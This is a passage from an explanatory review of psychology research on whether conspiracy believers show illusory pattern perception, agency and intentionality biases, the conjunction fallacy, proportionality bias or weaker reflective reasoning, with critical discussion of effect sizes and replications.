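Van Prooijen and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict. One is that Dieguez and colleagues chose strings that varied in complexity, including some that chance would hardly ever produce, such as 12 identical letters. Calling those strings non-random is correct, so a single score mixed real and illusory pattern detection. The other is that at least two of the samples were students, and some earlier studies had found that errors about probability were associated with paranormal belief in the general population but not at universities.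 Both explanations are plausible, though the second implies that education might explain the link.

Van der Wal and colleagues suggest instead that Xs and Os meant nothing to participants, so the task never engaged their desire to make sense of events. This explanation fits poorly with the first experiment, in which the researchers mentioned coins and sports teams.

### Objects hidden in noise

Signal detection analysis distinguishes real detections from illusory ones. In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, Müller and Hartmann (2023) applied it to 723 people, whom psychology students in Bern had recruited from their friends and relatives. Each participant viewed 200 grainy images. Half the participants judged whether each image contained a face, and the rest judged whether it contained a house. Half of the first 100 images contained the object they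 were looking for. In the second 100, either a quarter or three quarters did, and participants knew which.

People with stronger paranormal beliefs more often saw objects in images that had none, were worse at telling the two kinds of image apart, and were readier to say "yes". They missed no fewer of the real objects, which suggests they weren't just saying "yes" to everything. The effect was small. When half the images contained an object, people reported seeing one in about 22% of the empty images, and a person one standard deviation higher in paranormal belief would have done so in about 24%.

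The results for conspiracy beliefs were less consistent. Neither conspiracy mentality nor belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories predicted response bias or the overall rate of false alarms. People higher in conspiracy mentality were slightly worse at distinguishing images that contained an object from those that didn't, with a difference of 0.03 in d′ compared with an average of 1.57. Conspiracy mentality was linked to false alarms only when three quarters of the images contained an object. In that condition, someone one standard deviation higher in conspiracy mentality would be expected to have a false alarm rate of about 29% rather than 26%.

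Perhaps believers rely more on their expectations once they are used to finding something. Müller and Hartmann offer a similar explanation, but they also note that this condition had few empty images, so a handful of errors could raise a person's error rate considerably. They did not preregister their analyses, and without an independent replication the result is weak support for the pattern theory. It is more suggestive that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs were more confident when they saw an object that was not there.

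Other picture experiments have mostly found links of a similar size. Hartmann and Müller (2023) found in an earlier study, *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, that people who reported more objects in pure noise believed more in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Van der Wal and colleagues showed 216 Americans ten pictures of random static and two with a faint hidden image. People who saw something in the static tended to believe more in conspiracy theories (r = 0.17), while those who saw the real images tended to believe less (r = −0.16). Believers in that sample therefore tended to make more errors of both kinds, which could reflect a difference in perception or less attention to the screen.

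Lin, Kluen and O'Doherty (2025), in *Perceiving patterns under uncertainty*, studied how people decide whether a blurry image contains an object. They showed 406 Americans sequences of images that became clearer over two and a half seconds, and paid a bonus for good performance. Stronger believers in conspiracy theories were very slightly less accurate on sequences that contained only noise (r = −0.097, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). Belief was more clearly linked to speed, with stronger believers answering faster whether or not there was an object (r = −0.2 between belief and response time).

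Lin and colleagues then fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence that stops when it reaches a boundary. Stronger believers had boundaries closer together (r = −0.14), meaning that they decided on less evidence. On this account, believers differ in how soon they stop looking rather than in how they perceive patterns, and hasty answers are more often wrong when a picture is noisy. Participants who wanted to get through 150 trials quickly would behave the same way, although the bonus gave them a reason not to.

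### From coin tosses to world events

Conspiracy theories rarely concern events as random as a coin toss. As van der Wal and colleagues point out, the deaths of President Kennedy and Princess Diana certainly had causes, but people disagree about what they were. The researchers therefore asked people about real correlations that are probably not due to chance but involve no obvious direct cause. For example, countries that eat more chocolate per person win more Nobel Prizes. A plausible explanation is a third factor, wealth, which might pay for both chocolate and laboratories.

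Among 195 Americans, those who tended to think that one of two correlated things directly caused the other also tended to believe conspiracy theories (r = 0.39). In a second sample of 216, the correlation was 0.31, and some of the link remained after the researchers adjusted for education, thinking style and belief in magical causes. In that sample, seeing things in static correlated with conspiracy belief at only 0.17. Judging what explains a correlation is also closer to what conspiracy theorists do than seeing things in static is.

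The right answers are less certain than with coins, though. One of the six items said that people with higher incomes visit hospital more often, and a direct cause is believable there because treatment can be expensive. Believers were also somewhat more likely to accept that a third factor was responsible (r = 0.16 and 0.23), which is the sensible answer for several items. Part of the result may therefore be a readiness to agree with explanations in general. But when van der Wal and colleagues entered all the explanations into one analysis of the first sample, only belief in a direct cause predicted conspiracy belief.

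They also ran an experiment in which 211 people read about a journalist's sudden death or a mayor's poisoning. Some read that it was the latest of several similar cases, while others read that it was fairly isolated. Separately, the researchers told some participants that the cases were causally connected and others that they were not. Both kinds of information increased agreement that a plot was the explanation. On a 9-point scale, agreement averaged 4.93 for several similar cases versus 4.11 for isolated ones, and 4.94 for connected cases versus 4.17 for unconnected ones.

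This experiment shows that apparent connections can cause suspicion, which the coin experiments could not show, but it doesn't show that the suspicion is an error. A plot to poison mayors is more likely than unrelated accidents to produce several connected poisonings, so by Bayes' rule anyone told of a connection should think a plot more probable. The experiment would reveal a bias only if people had raised their estimates by more than the information warranted, and nobody can say how large an increase was warranted for an invented mayor.

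Seeing patterns in coin tosses overlaps very little with seeing them in world events, which suggests that the two judgements don't draw on the same ability. In an experiment with 401 Americans, Van Prooijen and colleagues found that people who saw patterns in coin tosses also tended to see them in Pollock's paintings (r = 0.33), but were only slightly more likely to see them in world events (r = 0.15). The measure of world events had just three items and was not very reliable, though correcting for measurement error raises the correlation only to about 0.19.

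The statements about world events may not measure perception. Many events really are no coincidence, and a person can agree with that as a political opinion. In the same experiment, people who agreed with a blog post about hidden organisations were much more likely to endorse such statements (r = 0.52), which is unsurprising because the post and the statements express nearly the same idea. Dieguez told Live Science's *Myth Busted* that it had been unclear whether "nothing happens by accident" was something believers say or how they think. Evidence since then suggests it is mostly something they say. The coin and picture tasks in papers after *Connecting the dots* have usually found correlations between 0 and 0.2, which would account for at most 4% of the differences in belief.

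Even a small link between seeing patterns in randomness and believing conspiracy theories would mean that circumstances do not fully explain belief, provided careless answers did not produce the link. But someone could judge coin tosses very well and still see a plot in a cluster of deaths. Suppose she hears that three critics of a mining company have died within a year. To judge whether this is a coincidence, she needs to know how many critics the company has, how old they were and what the company has done before. She can work out the odds of coin tosses herself, but for these facts she depends on what other people have told her.

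## Do believers see intention and hidden causes too readily?

Someone can believe that the deaths of the three mining critics were no coincidence without accusing anyone, since dust from the mine might have killed all three. To believe in a conspiracy, they must also think that people meant the deaths to happen. Psychologists have proposed several biases that could lead to this second belief. People may detect intention where there is none, find a connected story more probable than its parts, or expect a big event to have a big cause.

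### Minds in mountains and moving shapes

Agency detection means attributing an event to the intention of some agent. The psychologist Justin Barrett argued that human brains are oversensitive to signs of agents because wariness kept our ancestors alive among predators and enemies. If this sensitivity varies between people, the most sensitive might more easily see a plan behind a car crash or an epidemic.

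Douglas, Sutton and colleagues (2016), in *Someone is pulling the strings*, tested this idea on 202 American online workers, who rated seven well-known conspiracy theories. The researchers measured agency detection in two ways. First, participants completed a 15-item questionnaire about anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human qualities to nonhuman things. In one item, they rated how far the average mountain has free will. Second, they watched a 90-second film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel used in 1944, in which two triangles and a circle move around and in and out of a box. Most of Heider and Simmel's viewers described the shapes as if they were people, saying, for instance, that one was chasing another. Douglas and colleagues asked their participants how conscious and purposeful the shapes seemed, and whether they behaved intentionally.

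Conspiracy belief correlated with anthropomorphism at 0.35 and with the film ratings at 0.17. A second study, with 330 people and 17 conspiracy statements, found correlations of 0.41 and 0.22.

The anthropomorphism results are stronger but easier to attribute to careless answering. Participants who clicked at random would score well above average on both the anthropomorphism questionnaire and the conspiracy scale, which would inflate the correlation between them. Random clicking would hardly affect the correlation with the film ratings, because the average rating in the second study was close to the midpoint of the scale. The film correlations of about 0.2 are therefore probably a better guide, though a general habit of giving high ratings could still inflate them.

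Seeing purpose in the film isn't clearly a mistake, either. The shapes move much as people would, and a viewer who calls their behaviour intentional may be thinking of the animator's intentions.

Douglas and colleagues also asked why people with less education tend to believe more conspiracy theories (r = −0.21 across the two studies). They concluded that agency detection accounts for the link, because less educated participants anthropomorphised more and those who anthropomorphised more believed more of the theories. But the film ratings were unrelated to education, so they cannot explain the link. The coefficients from the second study suggest that anthropomorphism explains only about a seventh of it, and education still predicted belief after adjustment for anthropomorphism. The data are also correlational, so they don't show that schooling makes anyone less inclined to see agents.

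### On purpose or by accident?

Conspiracy theories are about people, who usually do have intentions, so a more relevant bias would be a tendency to assume that people do everything on purpose. The psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed that everyone starts from this assumption and needs effort to correct it. On her account, people who see someone sneeze at first take even that as deliberate.

*Intention Seekers* (Brotherton and French, 2015) used 12 of Rosset's sentences that can describe either an accident or a deliberate act, such as "She kicked the dog". Students in London wrote down the image that each sentence brought to mind, then said whether the person in it had acted on purpose. The 86 students in the analysis chose "on purpose" for 7.5 sentences on average. Those who chose it more often believed slightly more in conspiracies (r = 0.22). Brotherton's doctoral thesis, *Measurement Issues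 and the Role of Cognitive Biases in Conspiracist Ideation* (2013), reports that in the same data, the quarter of students with the strongest conspiracy beliefs read 8.3 sentences as deliberate on average, compared with 7.1 for the quarter with the weakest.

A second sample of 86 people seemed to confirm the result, with a standardised coefficient of 0.19 after adjusting for anthropomorphism. But working back from the published numbers, the simple correlation was only about 0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample that small. In the same sample, people who anthropomorphised more were no more likely to read the sentences as describing deliberate acts (r = −0.10). This weakens the idea that a single oversensitive detector causes both tendencies. Brotherton and French suggest that anthropomorphism may instead be a considered outlook, close to the New Age belief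 that the whole cosmos is alive.

The sentences have no right answers, because nobody can know whether the woman meant to kick the dog. Brotherton's thesis includes a task that has them, which the 2015 article does not report. A strap held a person's finger to a computer key, and viewers had to judge whether the person had pressed the key or a hidden motor had pulled it down. The motor pulled it down in all 16 clips. On average, the 129 participants judged 9.2 of the clips intentional, but believers did so no more often than sceptics (r = −0.13, opposite to the prediction and consistent with chance). The sample contained few strong believers, and some participants suspected that the clips were identical, so the result is not decisive against the theory. But it does not support the theory either, and this was the only one of these tasks in which a judgement of intention was certainly wrong.

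Other researchers have also had mixed results. One attempt to replicate Rosset's original findings failed, and *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, a later review of biases in delusions and conspiracy theories, notes that not all studies find a link between conspiracy belief and the intentionality bias itself. Where a link exists, conspiracy belief could also be the cause of the bias. Someone who already thinks that powerful people plan most events might well imagine a kick as deliberate.

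### When two things seem likelier than one

The conjunction fallacy, which Ana committed over the weedkiller tests, has a clearer standard of error. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term cannot be more than 1, so P(A and B) cannot be more than P(A).

In *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy*, Brotherton and French (2014) asked participants about a fictional man, Patrick, who tests drugs for a pharmaceutical company and discovers that one of its products is linked to heart disease. Participants judged the chances out of 100 that Patrick's data were lost in a computer failure, that the company took him off the project, and that both happened.

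Suppose 30 of every 100 people in Patrick's position lose their project. If computer failures are unrelated to losing a project and affect one person in ten, about 3 of the 30 will also lose their data. If the company usually destroys the data of people it removes, the number might be 27. Someone who suspects a cover-up can therefore reasonably estimate 27 instead of 3, but the estimate can't exceed 30 because only 30 people lose their project.

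People often judge two claims together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. In the best-known example, from 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Many participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge likelihood by how well a description fits, and the longer description fits Linda better. A plot that ties together many odd details might appeal for the same reason.

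Brotherton and French gave 91 members of the public 24 short stories, of which eight hinted at a conspiracy, eight at something paranormal and eight at neither. They counted an error whenever someone rated two events happening together as more likely than either event alone. Participants made 8.2 errors on average, and those with stronger conspiracy beliefs made more (r = 0.37). The half of the sample with stronger conspiracy beliefs averaged 9.7 errors, compared with 6.6 for the other half. The correlation was 0.36 for both neutral and conspiratorial stories. In a second study, 95 psychology students read only neutral and conspiratorial stories, and the overall correlation was 0.29.

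These are among the larger correlations for any of the reasoning errors. A general habit of giving high ratings cannot easily produce them, because an error depends on how a person's own answers compare with each other. But careless answering could, because someone who wrote three random numbers for each story would make an error about two thirds of the time, or 16 times in 24, twice the average. The researchers tested the first sample individually and in person, so it probably contained fewer such people than an online survey would.

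A later study by Albert Wabnegger and colleagues, reported in PsyPost's *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction fallacy* (2021), found that believers in coronavirus conspiracy theories and religious people made more conjunction errors in contexts related to their worldviews. This suggests that familiar stories contribute to these errors, along with any general weakness with probability.

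### Are people answering a different question?

Many of these "errors" may be sensible answers based on a different reading of the question than the researchers intended. Someone who sees "Patrick is taken off the project" listed beside "Patrick's data were lost and he is taken off the project" may take the first to mean that Patrick kept his data. If 27 of the 30 people who are taken off a project also lose their data, only 3 are taken off and keep it, so on this reading it is correct to rate the combination as more likely.

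People may instead be judging which story best explains the evidence. Suppose Patrick's data have vanished. One claim is that his managers wanted him off the project, and a second is that they wanted him off the project and had his data deleted. The second claim makes the loss nearly certain, while the first leaves it largely to chance, so the second has the higher likelihood and is in that sense the better explanation. But it cannot be more probable than the first, because whenever it is true, the first is true too. A person who treats the better explanation as the more probable one will tend to favour detailed plots over vague suspicions.

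The evidence does not settle how far this objection goes. Rogers, Davis and Fisk wrote 16 of the 24 stories. In *Paranormal belief and susceptibility to the conjunction fallacy*, they asked some people for a probability and others for the number of cases out of 100. Thinking in cases should make it easier to notice that one group contains the other, but the wording made no difference. On the other hand, the fallacy is strongest when the combination suggests a motive or a cause, as one would expect if people were rating explanations. Even some of the neutral stories have this feature, such as one about a warm summer's day and people sitting in a pub's beer garden. Participants with better qualifications in mathematics, statistics or psychology also made no fewer errors, which is odd if the cause is ignorance of probability.

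Misreading the question would explain why the error is so common, but it explains the correlation with conspiracy belief only if believers misread it more often. Researchers could test this by spelling out each option ("taken off the project, whether or not his data were lost") and checking whether believers still made more errors. If they did not, believers might differ from others in their interest in explanations rather than in their arithmetic. That interest could still lead them to give too much credence to a conspiracy theory whose parts fit together well.

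### Do big events need big causes?

Many people find it hard to accept that one unremarkable man with a rifle killed President Kennedy. Proportionality bias is the tendency to expect the size of a cause to match the size of its effect. This expectation is often right, since a loud crash usually comes from a heavy object, but it fails where small causes can grow, as when one infection starts an epidemic.

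In 1979, Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques showed people a headline about a gunman who either killed a president or missed. People were more inclined to suspect a conspiracy when the president died. But this may not have been a bias, because participants thought conspirators were more likely to succeed than a lone gunman. Suppose they initially put the chance of a conspiracy at 25%, and thought that conspiracies succeed 60% of the time and lone gunmen 30%. By Bayes' rule, a death should raise their estimate to 40%, and a miss should lower it to 16%.

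Leman and Cinnirella (2007), in *A major event has a major cause*, tried to separate the effect of a president's death from the effect of the gunman's skill. Each of their 64 participants read one of four reports of a shooting, in which the president was hit and died, was hit but survived, was missed and survived, or was missed but died of an unrelated cause. People suspected a conspiracy more when the president died, even if the bullet had missed.

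That is harder, though not impossible, to defend as a calculation. A president's death from something else after a failed assassination is a suspicious coincidence, and participants may not have believed that the causes were unrelated. The groups were also small, with about 16 people for each report.

In 2012, Robyn LeBoeuf and Michael Norton gave participants a story in which the assassination of a small country's president led, through a chain of events, to attacks on Britain. The British prime minister then either declared war or calmed things down. Participants were more likely to blame the assassination on a plot within the president's own government if war followed. The prime minister's later decision has almost no bearing on who fired the shot, so this is the best evidence of a genuine bias. The effect was smaller in a similar experiment on Kennedy's assassination, in which some participants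 read that his death had prolonged the Vietnam War and led to 40,000 more American deaths.

An experiment in Brotherton's thesis failed to extend these results. Each of 102 students read one of three versions of a mock newspaper report, in which a bomb under an office building killed nobody, 6 people or 600. The report put the difference down partly to luck. Average agreement that the bomber was part of a political conspiracy was 4.40, 4.15 and 4.64 on a 7-point scale, differences that chance could easily produce. Students were also no more likely to think that someone had framed the suspect when more people died. The study is weak evidence against the bias, because a bomb under an office building is a major event even if nobody dies. The groups were also small. With about 34 students per version, a comparison of two versions would miss a difference of half a standard deviation almost half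 the time. But the study does suggest that raising the number of deaths is not enough to create suspicion.

Even if the bias is real, it does little to explain who believes conspiracy theories. Leman and Cinnirella found that the effect of the president's death was unrelated to how strongly people believed real-world conspiracy theories. In Brotherton's study, by contrast, prior belief in conspiracy theories did predict suspicion about the bomb (r = 0.32). If nearly everyone expects big events to have big causes, this could explain why Kennedy's death attracts more theories than a minor official's, but not why some people accept those theories and others don't.

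Part of the effect may also come from doubt about the official story rather than attraction to a plot. A project summary by Natasha Dore describes two experiments about fictional major events, based on a model by the psychologist Andy Vonasch. People were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about an event when its official cause was small, and disbelief in that cause explained the difference.

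### Why a false alarm can be worth it

Barrett's argument about wary ancestors relies on the difference in cost between a false alarm and a missed danger. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of the danger × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

Suppose a hunter hears rumours that men from the next valley plan to attack. If he hides, he loses a day's food. If he is at home during an attack, the harm is as bad as losing 100 days' food. He should therefore hide whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. If 2% of such rumours are true, then over 50 rumours he loses 50 days' food by always hiding, compared with an expected loss of 100 by ignoring them all. He does better by hiding every time, even though 49 of the 50 rumours are false.

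This result holds only if the hunter loses little by hiding. If hiding meant losing ten days' food, he should ignore any rumour with less than a 10% chance of being true. Some modern responses to suspected plots, such as refusing treatment for a serious illness, risk great harm. The argument also justifies taking precautions but not believing the rumour, since the hunter can hide while thinking it 98% likely that nobody is coming.

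### By-product or adaptation?

*Conspiracy Theories: Evolved Functions and Psychological Mechanisms* (van Prooijen and van Vugt, 2018) compares two accounts of how evolution might have produced conspiracy beliefs. In the first, the beliefs are a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. People look for patterns to learn what causes what, and they detect agents to deal with one another. They also watch for threats and notice who is allied with whom. When all four abilities respond to the same ambiguous event, people may come to believe that a secret group is planning harm. That belief would have no function, like the navel, which is a by-product of the umbilical cord.

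In the second account, suspicion of conspiracies is itself an adaptation. Hostile groups that planned attacks in secret were a frequent cause of death among human ancestors, so people who detected such groups and acted against them left more descendants. Van Prooijen and van Vugt favour this account, though they call the support for it tentative.

Much of the evidence they review fits both accounts. In one experiment, researchers paired photographs of faces with mild electric shocks and an unpleasant noise. Participants' learned fear persisted only for the faces of men from another group. This suggests that people are especially wary of men from other groups, but it also fits the by-product account, which already assumes a system for noticing threats. The benefit of erring towards false alarms doesn't help decide between the accounts either, since it would favour an oversensitive detector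 for predators as much as one for plots.

Correlations between individuals, like those in the experiments on agency detection, are a poor test of either account. If everyone were equally prone to detect agency, that tendency could be essential to conspiracy beliefs without correlating with them. A weak correlation therefore counts against agency detection as an explanation of why some people believe conspiracy theories and others don't, but not against either account of why people in general can believe them.

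The accounts differ on how specifically suspicion should respond to coordinated groups. Suppose a village well is poisoned, and researchers vary the suspects: a rival family whose members have been meeting at night, an equal number of unconnected enemies, or one powerful enemy. If suspicion is an adaptation to hostile coalitions, the family should arouse more suspicion than equally threatening but unconnected enemies, and should prompt responses suited to opposing a group, such as gathering allies. If suspicion is a by-product, people's separate sensitivities to patterns, agents, threats and alliances should account for it without a specialised system. This test would still be hard to interpret, because someone who is good at noticing both threats and alliances would also react most strongly to the family.

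## Does better reasoning protect against conspiracy beliefs?

Many psychologists hold that people who believe conspiracy theories tend to accept them without stopping to question them. They argue that a theory may feel right at first, but people who habitually check their first impressions are more likely to notice what is wrong with it.

### The bat and the ball

Psychologists measure the habit of checking with the cognitive reflection test, a short set of trick questions. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Many people think at once of 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then

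x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so x is 0.05, or 5 cents. The sum is easy, and the hard part is doubting an answer that comes to mind so readily. Someone who can't do the sum will also get it wrong, so a low score may reflect weak arithmetic as well as haste.

The test relies on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. When a witness dies a week before a trial, murder comes to mind quickly. Asking how many witnesses die of natural causes before trials takes more effort.

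People who think more intuitively tend to believe more conspiracy theories, but the link is modest. In two meta-analyses cited by Biddlestone and colleagues, thinking style correlated with conspiracy belief at 0.19 (Yelbuz et al., 2023) and at 0.15 to 0.21 (Bowes et al., 2023). Low cognitive ability correlated with conspiracy belief at 0.16 in Bowes et al. and at 0.13 in a separate meta-analysis (Stasielowicz, 2022).

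Squaring these correlations shows that thinking style accounts for about 2% to 4% of the variation in belief. If both traits follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.19, about 56% of the less reflective half of the population would have above-average conspiracy belief, compared with 44% of the more reflective half.

*Analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories* (Swami, Voracek and colleagues, 2014) reports slightly larger correlations, based on people's descriptions of their own thinking. Among 990 people in London, those who described themselves as more analytical believed less in conspiracy theories (r = −0.25), and those who said they relied more on intuition believed more (r = 0.21). Seven measures of thinking style together explained 8% of the variation in belief.

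### Can experimenters make people think harder?

A correlation doesn't show that thinking harder would lower belief, so Swami and colleagues also ran three experiments. In the first, 112 students rated a list of conspiracy theories and returned about five weeks later to unscramble ten sets of words into sentences. For half the students, five of the sets contained words such as "analyse", "ponder" and "rational", meant to prompt analytical thinking. Average belief in this group fell from 3.21 to 2.63 on a 9-point scale, while the control group's fell only from 3.27 to 3.20.

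In the other two experiments, Swami and colleagues printed some questionnaires in a grey, handwriting-like font, because earlier work had suggested that people think more carefully when text is hard to read. Among 189 students, belief fell from 3.06 to 2.66 with the difficult font and hardly changed with a plain one. Among 140 members of the public, those with the difficult font scored lower on general conspiracy belief and on belief in theories about the 2005 London bombings. In this second group, 35% of those with the difficult font noticed the error in a question about how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the Ark, compared with 12% of those with the plain font.

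All the main results supported the hypothesis, but only narrowly. If the manipulations had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large 1.8%, 3.4%, 1.4% and 4.6% of the time, all a little under the usual 5% threshold. A real effect of the size Swami and colleagues reported would usually have produced at least one much clearer result.

Većkalov, Gligorić and Petrović (2024), in *No evidence that priming analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*, repeated the word task with 302 people and the font experiment on the public with 488. This was a Registered Report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. Neither manipulation reduced conspiracy belief, and neither made people think more analytically. The replications therefore can't show whether thinking more analytically would reduce conspiracy belief, but they remove most of the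 reason to trust the original experiments.

Even if the result had replicated, it might have meant only that analytical thinking makes people doubt any statement, because every statement Swami and colleagues used to measure belief asserted a conspiracy. Bago, Rand and Pennycook addressed this in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* by including official explanations as well as conspiratorial ones. For Princess Diana's death, for example, some participants read about a drunk driver going at twice the speed limit, and others about a plot by the royal family and MI6. Participants in the main condition answered twice, first under a strict deadline while holding other information in memory, which left little capacity for reflection, and then with as much time as they liked.

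The extra time made no difference with well-known theories. With obscure ones, it helped people tell official explanations from conspiratorial ones, but only if they began with a strongly conspiratorial or strongly anti-conspiratorial outlook. This is puzzling because if deliberation exposes errors, people in the middle should have improved too, and if people mainly use it to fit new claims to what they already think, the most conspiratorial participants should have got worse. The result needs repeating before it can support a theory. The contrast between familiar and obscure theories is easier to understand, since most people have already made up their minds about Diana and extra time gives them no new information.

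Whether reflection lowers conspiracy belief is still an open question. In *Reflection predicts and leads to decreased conspiracy belief*, Bayrak, Sümer and colleagues (2025) conclude that it does, and they attribute the limits of earlier experiments to weak manipulations. If they are right, the effect depends on getting people to reflect seriously, and having them unscramble a few sentences is apparently not enough.

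### When rejecting everything looks clever

The link between poor reasoning and conspiracy belief can also be criticized as circular, because a questionnaire that lists only unwarranted theories gives good scores to people who dismiss any talk of plots. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024) make the same objection in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*

Their own work on attitudes to democracy gives this argument some support. People with higher scores on the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale were less supportive of democratic principles, but the link collapsed when the researchers adjusted for belief in implausible statements unrelated to conspiracies. The apparent effect of conspiracy belief may have been an effect of believing implausible things.

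If that also explains the link with reasoning, the link should weaken or vanish for plausible conspiracy theories. Robson and colleagues report that Hattersley and colleagues (2022) found that flawed reasoning was associated with belief in implausible theories but not in plausible ones.

Marius Frenken, Annika Reusch and Roland Imhoff (2024) found the same with theories about fictitious people and places, which they used so that nobody could rely on what they had already heard. *The divergent psychology of plausible versus implausible conspiracy theories* (Dolan, 2024) describes how 122 German students first rated 11 theories, and the researchers kept three that the students thought plausible and three that they thought implausible. One plausible theory was that a group of rich investors and a media owner had rigged the stock market. One implausible theory was that the government of "Lumaria"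 had staged a terrorist attack on a train station to win back support before an election. A new sample of 271 people then rated all six. Those who did worse on the cognitive reflection test, or who found meaningless but grand-sounding sentences profound, believed the implausible theories more. Neither measure was related to ratings of the plausible theories.

But a theory counted as implausible in this study only because students had rated it that way. The Lumarian government is fictional, so there is no fact about whether it attacked the station, and real governments have staged attacks. The result may show only that good reasoners agree with students about which stories sound far-fetched.

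Frenken and colleagues' second study, with 292 people, avoided this problem by changing the evidence instead of the theory. Participants read one sentence about a fictitious event and rated four possible explanations, one of them a conspiracy. They then received more information in two stages and rated the explanations again after each. The information supported the conspiracy for some participants and an innocent explanation for others, so the same theory could end up well supported or discredited. People with weaker reasoning skills gave more credence to the discredited conspiracies, but reasoning skills were again unrelated to ratings of the supported ones.

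Conspiracy mentality predicted higher ratings in both cases, and more strongly for the discredited theories. Dolan takes this as a sign that suspicious people resist evidence against a plot. But different priors could explain part of this result. Suppose one person thinks a plot is 50% likely and another thinks it is 10% likely, and both learn something nine times as likely if there was no plot. By Bayes' rule, the first should fall to 10% and the second to about 1%. The first person would still be more suspicious, even though both responded correctly to the evidence.

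Priors less easily explain why the link was stronger for discredited theories. If the evidence had been equally strong in favour of the plot, the same two people would have ended at 90% and 50%, a wider gap than between 10% and 1%. So suspicious participants may have responded too little to the evidence against a plot. But participants gave ratings from 1 to 7, not probabilities, so the comparison is less firm than if they had stated their odds at each step.

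### Telling real plots from unsupported ones

Robson and colleagues studied the question using their 16 verified and 16 unverified real-world claims. Their three studies, with 247, 663 and 343 people, included a seven-question version of the cognitive reflection test and 11 true-or-false questions about scientific reasoning, such as why a study needs a control group. They also tested general knowledge with statements such as "spiders have six legs".

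The first two tests showed the same pattern that Hattersley and Frenken had found. People with better scientific reasoning believed the unverified claims less (r between −0.23 and −0.34 across the three studies) but believed the verified ones about as much as anyone else (−0.05 to 0.06). Cognitive reflection correlated negatively with belief in the unverified claims (−0.19 to −0.29) and close to zero with belief in the verified ones. People with more general knowledge also tended to believe the unverified claims less, and in two of the three studies they believed the verified ones slightly more.

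People who did better on each of the three tests also tended to discriminate better between the two kinds of claim (r between 0.25 and 0.41). The link may be weaker in the general public, because Robson and colleagues mostly invited people who had firmly endorsed at least one of four implausible claims on a screening list or had rejected all four. Leaving out the undecided tends to enlarge correlations.

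A general readiness to call claims true was a much weaker predictor of reasoning. In the first two studies, people who accepted claims more readily did slightly worse on most of the tests, but this difference was no longer reliable after the researchers adjusted for discrimination.

In the second study, the researchers divided participants into good discriminators, indiscriminate believers and indiscriminate sceptics, a grouping they chose after collecting the data. Good discriminators scored at least 0.7 for discrimination (guessing gives 0.5). The table gives each group's average test scores.

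| | Indiscriminate believers | Indiscriminate sceptics | Good discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second study: people** | 258 | 205 | 200 |
| General knowledge (out of 100) | 71.1 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Cognitive reflection (out of 7) | 3.67 | 3.78 | 4.82 |
| Scientific reasoning (out of 11) | 5.63 | 6.17 | 7.66 |
| **Third study: people** | 129 | 98 | 116 |
| General knowledge (out of 100) | 71 | 72 | 80 |
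| Cognitive reflection (out of 7) | 3.75 | 4.53 | 5.30 |
| Scientific reasoning (out of 11) | 5.64 | 6.50 | 7.92 |

In the second study, the good discriminators did better than both other groups on every test. The sceptics, who rejected nearly everything, seemed to reason no better than the believers, who accepted nearly everything, since the two groups did not differ reliably on any test.

The third study was the strongest test because Robson and colleagues had preregistered their predictions. The good discriminators again scored highest on every measure. The researchers had also predicted that believers and sceptics would not differ, but this held only for general knowledge. Sceptics did better on cognitive reflection and scientific reasoning.

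Robson and colleagues point out that the sceptics were slightly better at discrimination (0.57 against 0.50), and that after adjusting for this the groups no longer differed reliably. This supports their view less than it sounds, because the adjustment also removed the good discriminators' advantage, and discrimination was what had defined them. In a separate analysis of the third study, people who called claims true more readily still did slightly worse on cognitive reflection after the same adjustment.

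The sceptics also scored higher on average in scientific reasoning in both studies. When the two are pooled, they led by about 0.6 questions out of 11, a difference chance would rarely produce. So blanket scepticism probably goes with slightly better reasoning than blanket belief, though both groups scored well below the people who could tell the claims apart.

When Robson and colleagues entered all their measures into one analysis, general knowledge and scientific reasoning each helped predict discrimination in every study, but cognitive reflection did not reliably improve the prediction in any of them. *Looking for Truth* reports a similar result from 409 Slovak adults. Their scientific reasoning predicted lower belief in conspiracy theories about both COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, while their analytic thinking predicted lower belief only in those about the war.

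Knowledge protects people in a different way from reflection, because no one can work out what happened in MKUltra just by reflecting. Trust in experts also predicted better discrimination in the second and third studies, even after adjustment for the reasoning tests. People who discriminate well may therefore do so because they read reliable sources and believe them, as much as because they think clearly.

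### Overconfidence

People who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong usually don't realize they made a mistake. Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand (2025), in *Overconfidently Conspiratorial*, propose that this misplaced confidence is a cause of conspiracy belief, since people who think their first answer is right have no reason to check it. In eight studies with 4,181 American adults, conspiracy believers overestimated their performance on tests of numeracy and perception.

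This finding can arise even if believers are no more confident than anyone else. Suppose everyone guesses that they got six questions out of ten right. Someone who got three has overestimated by three, while someone who got eight has underestimated by two. If believers do worse on the tests, they will look overconfident even though they made the same guess as everyone else. Pennycook and colleagues therefore adjusted for actual performance, and the link between overconfidence and conspiracy belief remained, as it did after adjustment for analytic thinking. But a short test measures ability imprecisely, so adjusting for performance probably removes only part of the problem.

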